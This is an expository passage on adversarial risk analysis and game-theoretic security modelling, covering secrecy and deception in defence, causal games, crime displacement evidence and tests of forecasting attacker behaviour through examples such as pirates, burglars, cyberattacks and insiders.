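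But she believes that he overestimates what was at Site 1. The best move in the simulation is to shift 15% of the total from Site 1 to Site 2, leaving 35% at Site 1 and 65% at Site 2. He infers from this that Site 1 had plenty to spare, and attacks Site 2 with probability 0.94. She then stops him with probability 0.06 × 0.35 + 0.94 × 0.65 = 0.63. If she moved much more than 15%, he would start to suspect that Site 1 was now the weaker site.

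The move is risky because it relies on her model of what he believes. If he has found out the original split, he attacks Site 1 and she stops him only 35% of the time. She should still make the move if she thinks the chance that he knows is below about 47%.

### When the defender moves again after the attack

In the *defend-attack-defend* template, the defender takes a measure, the attacker sees it and decides what to do, and the defender then responds to the result. The attacker's choice depends partly on how he expects her to respond.

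Rios Insua and colleagues apply this to the owner of a Spanish tuna boat that has to pass Somalia. She can do nothing, hire one armed guard for €50,000, hire two better-equipped guards for €150,000, or take the long route around Africa for €500,000. If pirates capture the boat, she can refuse to respond, pay a ransom of €2.3 million or call in the navy. The pirates can also choose among three similar boats.

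She assumes that a tougher defence leads them to expect a tougher response. With no guard, they think all three responses are equally likely. With one guard, they think a navy response is about 60% likely, and with two, about 90%.

| Defence | Chance that an attack succeeds | Published attack probability | Attack probability if they know she will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.40 | 0.193 | About 0.7 |
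| One guard | 0.10 | 0.018 | About 0.1 |
| Two guards | 0.05 | 0.0002 | About 0.03 |

Rios Insua and colleagues find that the boat's owner should hire one guard and pay the ransom if the pirates capture the boat. Only a very risk-averse owner should take the long route.

Paying is her best response after a capture whichever defence she chose, so the pirates in this model are wrong to expect the navy. Much of the guards' deterrent effect comes from that mistake. The last column uses the same model but assumes that the pirates know what she will do and remain unsure about the other owners. Attacks become several times more likely, but one guard is still the best choice unless she is very risk-averse. Paying once may also lead the pirates to expect payment next time.

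### Should she announce a measure or hide it?

Announcing a defence can persuade attackers to give up, but it can also send them to other targets. A secret defence doesn't deter anyone, but it works against attackers who have already chosen their target.

In the earlier example with two sites, a secret guard cuts the success rate at site X to 10%, so 22 of 100 planned attacks succeed. Suppose the defender instead announces the guard, and a share h of the 70 attackers bound for X give up while the rest switch to Y, where half of all attacks succeed. The number of successes is then 50 − 35h, so announcing the guard prevents more attacks than keeping it secret only if more than 80% of those 70 attackers give up.

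If the guard cut the success rate at X only to 40%, keeping it secret would leave 43 successes, and announcing it would be better if more than 20% gave up. The defender therefore has most reason to advertise a measure that deters attackers more than it stops them, but such a measure will not deter attackers much if they know how weak it is.

According to the game-theoretic analysis in *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015), a defender who publicly commits to a strategy can do better than she would in equilibrium if both sides moved simultaneously, because she may deter the attacker. Zhuang and Bier (2011), in *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, compare telling the truth, lying and saying nothing. In Zhuang and colleagues' summary of their findings, telling the truth is best when the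 attacker already knows what kind of defender he faces and honesty costs no more than the alternatives. Secrecy or deception can be better when he does not know her costs, the value of her assets or how well her defences work.

One of Zhuang and colleagues' examples shows how a lie can succeed. A target is worth 20 to both sides, and an attack costs the attacker 8. The defender can pay for police patrols, which leave an attack a 1/3 chance of success, or build a barrier, which leaves it a 1/2 chance. Patrols are expensive for 10% of defenders, and the attacker cannot tell which ones. These defenders build a barrier and claim to have patrols.

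An attacker who hears of patrols expects to gain 20 × (0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1/2) = 7, which is less than the attack would cost him, so he does not attack. Lying about patrols costs the defender 2, while real patrols would cost her 4. If she admitted to having a barrier, he would attack and she would lose 10 on average. The lie works because most claims about patrols are true. If more than 40% of them were false, he would attack.

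Guo, An and colleagues, in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, ask when police should hide a patrol. In their example, a police station has one patrol on half of all days and two on the rest. The police lose 12 if an attack succeeds in district A or B and 2 if it succeeds in district C, and the attacker gains whatever the police lose.

If the police reveal that they have two patrols and announce the odds of finding one in each district, they do best to cover A and B with probability 7/8 each and C with probability 1/4. Their expected loss is then 1.5 wherever the attacker strikes. If they instead put the second patrol in plain clothes, the attacker sees only one patrol and can't tell whether there is another. He attacks A or B, because there is a good chance that the police have only one patrol that day. On days when they have two, they always cover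 both A and B and lose nothing.

Guo and colleagues prove that when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the police do at least as well in an equilibrium where they can hide patrols as they do by announcing everything. Announcing can be better when the two sides' interests are not directly opposed. Suppose the police gain 8 from catching an attacker in C, while he loses no more than before. The announced odds leave him indifferent between the districts, and Guo and colleagues assume that he then picks the one the police prefer, which is C. The announcement is worth 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 2 = 0.5 to the police, compared with 0 for hiding the patrol.

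Whether the defender should keep her defences secret also depends on how well she knows the attacker. Bier found that a defender who is unsure of the attacker's preferences, but assigns sound probabilities to them, would rather make her defences public than keep them secret. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015) find secrecy more robust when a government is wrong about how much a terrorist values its targets. If its defences are visible, the government may spend too much on the most valuable targets or leave the less valuable ones undefended, whereas under secrecy it defends them all.

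### Deception by the attacker

The attacker can also mislead the defender. Zhuang and colleagues mention the Normandy landings of 1944. Before the landings, the Allies committed resources to places they did not intend to attack, so that the Germans would misjudge the landing site.

A defender who forecasts by counting past attacks is especially easy to mislead. Suppose the border force starts its count with one imaginary agent at each of the three ports, then sees five real agents in a row at port 1. It estimates a probability of 6/8 that the next agent will use port 1, and decides to introduce perfect checks there in secret. If the enemy foresaw this, the five agents may have been decoys, sent to keep the checks away from port 2.

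With the earlier detection rates, an agent gets in with probability 0.3 at port 1 and 0.8 at port 2. Each decoy the enemy sends through port 1 instead of port 2 reduces his expected number of entries by 0.5, so five reduce it by 2.5. Suppose that without the decoys he would have used port 2 throughout, and the force would have put the secret checks there. His next agent would then have had no chance of getting in, whereas with the decoys that agent has a 0.8 chance. Using the decoys benefits the enemy if that agent's mission matters more to him than about three ordinary ones.

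This is another possible reason for an enemy to keep using a well-guarded port. A force that models his aims, instead of only counting his agents, will at least notice that his behaviour is odd. But it may wrongly conclude that he has a special interest in port 1, which would make the checks there look even more attractive.

The attacker can also attack to find out what the defences are. He learns more when the defences make a bigger difference to whether an attack succeeds. In another of Zhuang and colleagues' examples, he starts out 90% sure that the defender is weak. An attack succeeds with probability 1/3 against a weak defender and 1/5 against a strong one. A failed attack lowers his confidence that she is weak only to 88%, and a success raises it to about 93%. Perfect checks at port 1 are much easier to test for, because a single agent who gets through proves that they are not there.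 The force could hide the checks by deliberately letting a suspected test through, but one agent would then get in.

An attacker who learns whether one target is guarded can sometimes work out whether others are too. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) describes a defender with two guards for four targets, whose expected utility is 0 if the attacker learns nothing. In one arrangement, the defender guards targets 1 and 2 together or leaves both unguarded. An attacker who finds out whether target 1 has a guard then also knows whether target 2 has one, and the defender's expected utility falls to −4/3. The defender can give away less by varying which targets are guarded together.

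Decoys are also useful to defenders. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026), an attacker moves through a network looking for the one asset that matters, while watching where the defender sends reinforcements. Reinforcements sent to a decoy don't directly strengthen the real asset, but they may lead the attacker the wrong way and give the defender more time to strengthen it.

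### Why the order of moves matters

Ramiah and colleagues' assumption that the attacker reacts without trying to deceive leads to several convenient conclusions, which hold only under certain conditions:

| Conclusion | When it fails |
|---|---|
| An attacker who has not heard of a measure behaves as he did before | He guesses that the defender will take it |
| If the defender does nothing, he has nothing to react to | He believes a rumour or a bluff |
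| Records of the idle system show what he would normally do | He behaved that way because he knew she was watching |
| Once he knows the measure, his own aims and abilities settle his reaction | She can respond afterwards, so he also has to predict her |

The case in the first row undermines the earlier result that free checks cannot hurt the force while the agent is unaware of them. If the enemy merely suspects that the force will tighten port 1, he may send his agent to port 2 from the start. The force's records already reflect any effect of that suspicion on the idle system, but a public debate about border security could strengthen the suspicion before the force acts.

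All four problems disappear if the defender makes one final choice that the attacker can see, the attacker then makes one choice of his own, and nothing he did earlier was meant to influence her. He does not have to guess her choice, so she does not have to model his guess, and his choice comes too late to change hers.

A defender can sometimes create this situation by committing herself publicly, but simplifying the problem this way may increase her loss. In the game with one guard, if she announces that the guard will be at X, the attacker will certainly choose Y and she will lose 1. If she instead announces only the equilibrium odds and keeps the actual location secret, her expected loss falls to 0.75, and she still does not need to know what he would have guessed.

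## How do causal games represent who knows about an intervention?

A defender can announce the odds of finding a guard at each site without revealing where the guard is, so a model of her problem has to record who knows what. Ramiah and colleagues model the problem from the defender's side and add a node for what the attacker learns. Computer scientists have developed another kind of diagram, the *causal game*, which treats all players the same way.

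Causal games grew out of the *multi-agent influence diagram*, which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced in 2001. This is an influence diagram with more than one decision-maker, each with their own decision and utility nodes. Leaving out the arrow from a fact to one player's decision hides the fact from that player but not from the others.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, use an example from economics in which a worker, who may be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university, and a firm then decides whether to offer them a job. One arrow runs from the worker's temperament to their decision, and another from that decision to the firm's. No arrow runs from temperament to the firm's decision, because the firm sees only whether the worker has a degree. A diagram like this never needs to be bigger than the matching game tree and can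 be far smaller.

In a causal game, the arrows between uncertain events must be causal whatever the players decide to do, a requirement that Koller and Milch's diagrams don't have. An analyst can therefore use a causal game to predict the effects of an intervention.

### A second node for every variable

A player's *decision rule* lists what they will do in each possible situation, and their *policy* is the full set of their decision rules. Hammond and colleagues give every variable in the game a second node that holds what governs it: a table for an uncertain event or a utility, or a decision rule for a decision.

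Arrows can also run between these extra nodes. An arrow into a player's rule means that the player would adapt the rule if the node the arrow comes from changed. For example, the firm's rule depends on the share of workers who are lazy, the firm's own payoffs and the worker's rule. It does not depend directly on the worker's payoffs, because a firm that knows how workers behave does not also need to know their payoffs. The worker's rule also depends on the firm's rule, so these arrows can form a cycle.

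An ordinary causal graph has no such arrows, so an analyst can replace one factor and leave the rest unchanged. The extra arrows in a causal game show where other factors may also change because somebody reacts to the intervention.

Suppose a burglar can enter a shop by the front door or the back door, or stay at home. The police catch him with probability 0.2 at the front and 0.4 at the back. He gains 10 if he gets away and loses 10 if they catch him. The owner loses 10 if the burglar gets away and nothing otherwise. The burglar's expected gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 at the front and 2 at the back, so he uses the front. The owner can pay 1 to install a camera that raises the probability of capture at the front to 0.8.

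The extra node for capture holds these probabilities, and an arrow runs from it to the burglar's rule because his best choice of door depends on them. If the camera is secret, the analyst works out his rule from the old probabilities before changing them. If he can see the camera, she changes the probabilities first, so his rule takes the camera into account. The front door is then worth −6 to him, and he uses the back door.

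| | Where he enters | Probability of capture | Owner's expected loss, with the camera's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camera | Front | 0.2 | 8 |
| Secret camera | Front | 0.8 | 3 |
| Open camera | Back | 0.4 | 7 |

Hammond and colleagues call the open camera a *pre-policy* intervention, because the burglar can take it into account when he chooses his policy, and the secret one a *post-policy* intervention. The names refer to what the burglar knows, not to when the camera was installed, so a camera that has been up for a year is still post-policy if he doesn't know about it.

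A post-policy intervention comes from outside the game, so the attacker does not suspect it. If he knows that shop owners sometimes hide cameras, the game should include the camera as a decision by the owner, with no arrow from it to his decision. In equilibrium, the owner then installs a hidden camera with probability 1/3, and the attacker uses the front door with probability 1/6. The police catch him 40% of the time, and her expected loss is about 6.3. Most of the secret camera's benefit therefore came from the attacker not suspecting that it might exist.

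### Who would adapt?

Drawing an arrow into someone's decision rule assumes that they would respond to a change in whatever the arrow comes from. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent by this kind of response, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

In one example, a mouse can go left or right across ice, but it slips and goes the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so heading right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 chance of getting it. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that learns of the change will start going left, so it counts as an agent. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the water, but it isn't an agent because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

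Whether a system is an agent can depend on where the analyst draws its boundary. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep working as before. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, the copies of a computer worm already in circulation may not adapt to a new defence, but the worm's author can write another version.

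Kenton and colleagues also give a procedure for finding agents by experiment, which changes one part of a system at a time and checks whose behaviour shifts. This is practical in a software simulation but much harder with a real attacker, because he has to know about each change for the test to work, and he learns something about the defences each time.

### When one question has several answers

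The burglar always had one clear best choice, so each version of the camera had one predicted result. Games with two strategic players often have several equilibria, in which case Hammond and colleagues give one answer for each equilibrium.

In the job example, half of all workers are hard-working. A job is worth 5 to any worker, and going to university lowers a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. In some equilibria, nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone. The firm can then have any rule for hiring graduates, since it never meets one.

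Suppose somebody forces the worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge. The worker's expected utility is −1.5 if the firm's unused rule was to reject graduates and 3.5 if it was to hire them. Hammond and colleagues list only these two values, but any value in between is also possible, because the rule could be to hire some graduates at random.

The outcome is easier to predict when a public lottery sends half of all workers to university. The firm realises that a degree no longer reveals anything about temperament, so its best response is to hire everybody. The worker's expected payoff is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25 in every equilibrium. This fits Lucas's case for announcing clear rules.

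When different equilibria give different answers, an analyst can report the whole range, check whether a claim holds in every equilibrium, or assign each equilibrium a probability. The last option produces a single forecast, but the analyst has to choose the probabilities because the game does not supply them.

She also has to find the equilibria correctly. Hammond and colleagues apply their method to a British proposal to stop home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. Insurers would know about the ban before setting their prices, so it is a pre-policy intervention. In the model, two insurers both charge £244 for renewals before the ban. After it, they charge £288 and £250, which leaves customers worse off.

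However, the prices after the ban are not an equilibrium. The £38 cost of switching cancels out the saving, so customers of the dearer insurer who are willing to switch are indifferent between staying and leaving. If they leave, that insurer could win them back by cutting its price by £1. If they stay, the cheaper insurer has no reason to keep its price low, and could charge its own customers almost £296, which is what a policy is worth to them. The case shows how to represent an announced rule, but it is poor evidence that the ban would backfire.

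### Interventions that only some players see

Hammond and colleagues' interventions are visible to all players or to none. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) allow each player to know about a different set of interventions. For example, a worker might have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has a hiring quota that the worker doesn't know about.

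They prove that any intervention in a causal game can be built from four basic operations:

- replacing the probabilities of a variable, or fixing its value
- replacing what is in one of the extra nodes, such as a player's decision rule
- adding a variable
- removing a variable

To represent who knows what, the analyst arranges the operations in a sequence and has each player choose a policy at the point where the game matches that player's beliefs about it. A later operation can reverse an earlier one, so the analyst can also model a bluff.

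For example, to model a dummy camera at the shop, the analyst adds the camera, lets the burglar choose his rule, and then removes the camera. The burglar goes to the back door, where the police catch him with probability 0.4, so the owner's expected loss is 6 if the dummy is free. This is less than the 7 she expects with a real camera in plain view, because a real camera does nothing more once he has decided to avoid it. If he sees through the dummy, he returns to the front door and her expected loss is 8. The dummy is therefore the better choice if she thinks the probability that he sees through it is below one half.

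Secrecy helped the owner, but it can also destroy the value of a measure. Mishra and colleagues use a game in which a leader chooses T or B and a follower chooses L or R. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

| | Follower chooses L | Follower chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader chooses B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

T is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower expects T and chooses L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to B, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3. If the leader instead publicly commits to choosing T with probability 2/3 and B otherwise, the follower is indifferent between L and R, and if the follower picks R, the leader gets about 3.67 on average.

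If the leader commits to B in secret, the follower still chooses L. Mishra and colleagues give the leader's payoff as 2, but it is 1 in their own table. For any given choice by the follower, committing to B lowers the leader's payoff by 1, so the commitment benefits the leader only when the follower sees it.

The general procedure for answering such questions becomes impractical in large games. If a game has several equilibria, the procedure picks one at random, so two runs can give different answers to the same question.

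### What ARA does differently

A causal game needs a stated rule for how each player chooses. Usually, each player makes the best response to the others, but Hammond and colleagues also allow players who choose a nearly best response or even choose at random. They assume that all players know the game's probabilities and payoffs. They say an analyst could relax this assumption, but doing so would make the method more complicated.

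ARA instead assumes that the owner does not know the burglar's payoffs. Suppose she thinks that his loss if the police catch him, c, is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 25. Without a camera, or with a secret one, he always uses the front door. With an open camera, his expected payoff from the back door is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4c, so he uses it if c is below 15 and stays at home otherwise. She therefore gives each choice a probability of 0.5. Her expected loss with the open camera is 0.5 × 6 + 1 = 4, down from 7 when she was sure that c was 10. The secret camera is still better, with an expected loss of 3, but its advantage has fallen from 4 to 1.

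She gets a single number for each measure, where a causal game might have given her a range, but she has to justify her choice of 5 to 25. A causal game could represent the same uncertainty by adding a circle for c. Because the burglar sees the open camera before he chooses, the two methods would then agree on its value, as they do for Bayes-Nash equilibria.

ARA has its own two-sided diagram, the *bi-agent influence diagram*, which González-Ortega and colleagues showed how to solve in 2019. It looks like a two-player Koller and Milch diagram, but the analyst solves it only for the defender. She works backwards through the defender's decisions, and when she needs the probability of something the attacker chooses, she gets it from the attacker's part of the diagram by the usual ARA simulation. The diagram can represent a long series of moves by both sides, and neither side needs to know the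 other's payoffs.

### A cyberattack modelled both ways

The hybrid-threat study by Vonk and colleagues applies both approaches to one scenario. A state fears a major cyberattack on its power grids, ports and other essential services. It can take one of five measures or do nothing, and the attacker then decides whether to go ahead.

One version shows the attacker's decision as a circle, with an estimated attack probability for each measure, while the other shows it as a square, and he attacks whenever that benefits him more than holding back. Vonk and colleagues took their inputs from published work and seven junior analysts, turned them into probability distributions, and drew 1,000 variants of the scenario. They call the variants semi-synthetic because they were inspired by real measures but their numbers come from judgement.

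The table gives the averages implied by the published distributions, in millions of dollars. The expected loss is the cost of the measure plus the average damage, accounting for the chance that there is no attack. The last column shows how often each measure is the defender's equilibrium choice.

| Measure | Cost | Attack probability | Damage if attacked | Expected loss | Equilibrium choice, out of 1,000 |
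|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing intelligence with allies | 150 | 0.50 | 203 | 254 | 712 |
| Strengthening cyber resilience | 300 | 0.33 | 222 | 377 | 99 |
| Offensive cyber operations | 250 | 0.45 | 369 | 420 | 79 |
| Market restrictions on suppliers | 400 | 0.20 | 119 | 427 | 110 |
| Public threats of retaliation | 514 | 0.17 | 631 | 622 | 0 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 631 | 318 | 0 |

Vonk and colleagues report that, with estimated attack probabilities, market restrictions are most often the best choice despite their cost, because they both discourage attacks and limit the damage. Doing nothing is very rarely best. In equilibrium, the defender usually shares intelligence instead, and attacks occur in only 19 of the 1,000 variants. They attribute the difference to what the defender knows. If she knows exactly what would deter the attacker, she can pick the cheapest measure that is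 enough, and doesn't need market restrictions when sharing intelligence will do.

This explanation makes sense, but the published inputs do not support the ranking it assumes. With those inputs, sharing intelligence is best, with a total expected loss of about 254, and doing nothing comes second. Market restrictions cost about 400 before any attack. A defender who had to choose one measure without knowing which variant she was in would therefore share intelligence in this version too, so the two versions may disagree much less than they appear to. The published formula for the best measure adds the cost of each measure where it should subtract it, which may partly explain the published ranking.

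In a sensitivity analysis of the version with estimated probabilities, the attack probability influences the result more than any other input for every option except strengthening resilience, where it comes second to cost. Vonk and colleagues conclude that even a slightly better understanding of how the attacker would respond could greatly improve the assessment of a measure.

The equilibrium version has a separate problem because it assumes that the attacker sees what the defender has done. This is reasonable for market restrictions, which a government has to make public. But Vonk and colleagues say the defender does not reveal intelligence sharing to the attacker, so they give it the same estimated attack probability as doing nothing. In the equilibrium version, intelligence sharing still stops him from attacking in 697 of the 712 variants in which the defender chooses it.

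Those results depend on the attacker finding out about the sharing. Doing nothing is free, so the defender would have chosen it in any variant where he would not attack even without a defence. She never does, so he would attack an undefended target in all 1,000 variants. An attacker who had not heard about the sharing would think the target was undefended and attack. In causal-game terms, the equilibrium version treats a post-policy intervention as a pre-policy one.

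On the average figures, the defender loses 150 + 203 = 353 if she chooses secret sharing and the attacker is certain to attack. Stronger resilience could easily be the better choice, because she would lose about 304 if he saw it and did not attack. If she could tell him about the sharing without making it less effective, and that was enough to deter him, her loss would fall to about 154.

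## How well have the predictions been tested?

The hybrid-threat variants, like the earlier passport illustration, involve no real attacker, so they don't show whether anyone would behave as the models predict. Other researchers have measured what offenders did after real defences were introduced, and some have tested models of an opponent in simulations where they controlled the opponent's strategy.

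### What attackers did after past defences

US airports introduced metal detectors and stricter screening in the early 1970s, after a run of hijackings. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) looked for the effects in quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They modelled how the number of attacks of each type depended on the numbers of all types in recent quarters, then estimated how much six policies had changed the number of each type.

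Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges became more common. Stronger embassy defences reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. The Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which led to two laws in 1984 and a raid on Libya in 1986, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against US interests. These results are changes in the total number of attacks, so we can't tell whether would-be hijackers switched to kidnapping or other groups carried out the additional kidnappings.

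CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention measures, describes a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that pooled five studies of airport security. On average, tighter security meant about 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. The change in the total was not statistically significant.

This looks like almost complete switching, but four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they probably counted many of the same attacks. The total also gives equal weight to a hijacking and an assassination. A defender who thinks a hijacked airliner is much worse could regard the metal detectors as a success even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

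Later studies of terrorism found less switching. In *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018) found no support for the idea that security measures introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001 pushed attacks from targets inside the United States onto US targets abroad. *Incorporating Ideas of Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits into Evaluations of Counterterrorism* examined government action against animal-rights and environmental extremists and found no displacement. Several of the measures also seemed to reduce offences they were not aimed at.

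Good studies of terrorism are scarce. Public Safety Canada, summarising an older review, reported that there were almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. *Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks Against Soft Targets* (Marchment, Clemmow and Gill, 2025) sets out a plan for mapping how much evidence there is on protecting crowded places.

Criminologists have more data on ordinary crime. They call a shift of crime to other places, times or methods *displacement*, and a fall in crime beyond the protected target a *diffusion of benefits*. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting. Across 574 checks for these effects, it found signs of displacement in 26% and of diffusion in 27%. Two reviewers coded whether the evidence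 was "consistent with" each effect, which is weaker than showing that the measure caused it (Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, *Appendix A*). The Center adds that displacement, where it occurs, tends to be smaller than the gains from the measure.

CREST's newer review, *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, which covers research up to March 2021, found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it, or 55%. The two reviews may be broadly consistent despite their apparent disagreement, because one study can check for displacement in several ways and counts towards the 55% if any check finds it. A study that made three independent checks, each with a 26% chance of finding displacement, would have a 59% chance of finding it at least once.

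CREST also reports diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that measured it, and concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement. That comparison is less reliable, because researchers may have measured diffusion mainly where they expected to find it.

Most of the displacement was to nearby places. Only one study found that offenders had switched targets. After a scheme to mark household property, burglaries of homes fell and burglaries of businesses rose. After new security measures at the port of Rotterdam, the type of offender changed, as port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking. CREST warns that researchers know far less about changes of target, method or offender than about changes of place. Evaluators can easily count burglaries in nearby streets, but they may not think to check whether dock workers are taking bribes.

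### What the displacement evidence means for the models

Protecting a target generally moves some crime to other targets but also reduces the total. ARA can easily represent this partial displacement, because some attackers will find the remaining options worse than not attacking.

Diffusion is harder to explain, because attackers avoid targets whose defences have not changed. They may not know where the protection ends. In the example with two sites, half the attacks on site Y succeed, and a guard at X cuts the success rate there to 10%. Suppose an attacker bound for Y stays at home if he thinks his chance of success is below 30%. He hears about new guards and thinks the probability that Y has one is r. He then puts his chance of success at 0.5 × (1 − r) + 0.1 × r = 0.5 − 0.4r, and stays at home if r is above one half.

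The border model leaves this reaction out. Ramiah and colleagues assume that an agent outside port 2 ignores news of checks at port 1, which is sensible if he learns only about port 1. If he wonders whether port 2 has new checks too, the force needs to add a reaction at port 2 to the model, and the checks become more valuable than the model predicts.

This evidence can rule out crude assumptions, but it cannot confirm how likely a particular enemy is to attack. An average across burglars and car thieves could be accurate even if every forecast for a border agent were wrong.

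### Can anyone forecast how an opponent will act?

In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested an informal version of ARA's approach by asking people to forecast decisions in nine conflicts after thinking about how the parties would see them. They collected 101 forecasts from 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 107 from 103 second-year university students. Thinking about the other side's position did not make the forecasts more accurate.

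Acting out the conflict worked better. When novices took on the roles and interacted with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. Training in game theory did not help. Green (2017) compared 102 forecasts by 23 game theorists with 357 by students who used their own judgement, across eight conflicts. The game theorists were right 31% of the time and the students 32%.

These results are a reason for caution about ARA, but they don't test it, because the forecasters did not write down distributions for an opponent's aims and beliefs or calculate his best option from them. Researchers could test ARA by asking its analysts to forecast the same conflicts. If the analysts' forecasts were no more accurate than the students', the extra calculation would be hard to justify, and role-playing might be a better source of attack probabilities.

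Models trained on past incidents can predict where attackers will strike. In a field test for *A Hybrid Spatio-temporal Model for Wildlife Poaching Prediction*, rangers found over three times as much snaring in areas where the model predicted more poaching than where it predicted less, and twelve times as much per kilometre walked. The test is stronger because the researchers made these predictions before the rangers went out. But it compared places under existing conditions, so it did not show how poachers would respond to a new patrol.

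Forecasting targets is harder when attacks are rare. Slocombe and Monaghan (2025) discuss frameworks that rate how attractive sites are to terrorists, and say that evidence is lacking on whether these frameworks can predict which targets will be most attractive.

### A convoy and its simulated opponent

A simulation lets the researcher set the opponent's strategy and repeat the contest thousands of times. In *Adversarial Graph Traversal*, Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues (2026) simulate a convoy commander crossing a city with 36 junctions and 60 roads. Each road she uses has a cost, and each junction gives her a payoff the first time she reaches it. She has only rough beliefs about these amounts, but her opponent knows them exactly. Before each move, he can cut the payoff at one neighbouring junction by 30%.

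A Type 0 opponent cuts the payoff at the best neighbouring junction. A Type 1 opponent expects her to avoid that junction, so he usually targets the second best. The experiment varied four things:

- how far ahead she searches, with three methods
- whether she faces no opponent, Type 0 or Type 1
- whether her beliefs about average costs and payoffs are correct, 10% too low or 10% too high
- whether she allows for an opponent when she plans

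Banks and colleagues ran each of the 54 combinations on the same 100 simulated cities. The commander earned about 70 points on average with no opponent and between 30 and 40 with one. They report that assuming an opponent when there was none lowered her score by nearly 5 points, and that allowing for a real one raised it by a similar amount.

The published analysis of variance gives a closer estimate. It implies that allowing for an opponent lost her about 4.5 points on average when there was none and gained her about 3.4 when there was one. If she had to choose between the two ways of planning, she should allow for an opponent only if she thought the probability of having one was above about 57%. She could avoid this choice by including some probability of no opponent in her plan, but the experiment did not include that option. In one city used as an illustration, allowing for the opponent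 raised her reward from 29.6 to 41.2, much more than the average gain.

The gain may be small partly because she learns slowly. She starts with equal probabilities for the two types and updates them after each payoff she sees. Suppose she reaches a junction that was the best choice with probability 0.7 and the second best with probability 0.2, and the payoff there is three times as likely with a cut as without one. The relative likelihood of that payoff is then 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 = 2.4 under Type 0 and 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 = 1.4 under Type 1, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of Type 0 from 0.50 to 2.4/3.8 = 0.63.

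The commander's method raises the probability only to 0.54, because it treats the opponent as if he might change type before every move. After ten such observations she would put the probability at 0.69, while applying Bayes' rule directly would put it above 0.99. The opponent in the experiment keeps the same type throughout, so a commander who knew this could have learned much faster.

Both types of opponent come from the commander's own model, so neither can do anything she has not considered. The experiment shows that modelling an opponent can be worthwhile when she has considered all his possible strategies, but not how much she would gain against an insurgent who uses one she has not considered.

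### How wrong can the inputs be?

A defender can at least check how large an error in the forecast would change her decision. In the game with one guard and two sites, one set of beliefs gave a probability of 1/6 that the attacker would choose site X, so the ARA choice was to guard Y. If the true probability is p, guarding Y has an expected loss of 3p. The equilibrium strategy has an expected loss of 0.75 whatever the attacker does, so guarding Y is better only if p is below 1/4. Guarding Y therefore loses its advantage if the forecast is too low by just over eight percentage points.

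Both the earlier comparison of methods and Ekin and colleagues' hacker example showed that equilibrium analysis can be just as fragile when the two sides' interests are not directly opposed.

Some published ARA recommendations have had little checking of this kind. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019) say in *Insider threat modeling* that a robustness analysis of ARA is necessary but "has yet to be developed", though they cite earlier work that showed how to do one in principle.

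### An insider who prefers to fail

Joshi and colleagues model an organisation that fears an attack by one of its employees. It can buy software that detects unusual activity, invest in security measures and training, or carry out random audits. The insider sees which defence the organisation chose and launches a small, medium or large attack, and the organisation then decides whether to upgrade its defences. The model uses illustrative probabilities and utilities, and no data on how real insiders behaved.

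The table gives the organisation's expected utility for each size of attack, then the overall result under two sets of attack probabilities. One set is the organisation's direct judgement, and the other comes from ARA.

| Measure | Small attack | Medium attack | Large attack | Overall, direct judgement | Overall, ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | −13 | −0.25 | 11.5 | −9.9 | 8.8 |
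| Security measures and training | −23.5 | −7.5 | 8 | −7.6 | −10.65 |
| Random audits | −62.5 | −53 | −43.5 | −56.8 | −48.2 |

Direct judgement favours training and ARA favours anomaly detection, mainly because direct judgement gives a large attack on anomaly detection a probability of 0.05, while ARA gives it 0.84. ARA would still favour anomaly detection if the 0.84 were much too high. If all other attacks on anomaly detection were small and the forecast for training stayed the same, training would become the better choice only when the probability of a large attack fell below about 0.10.

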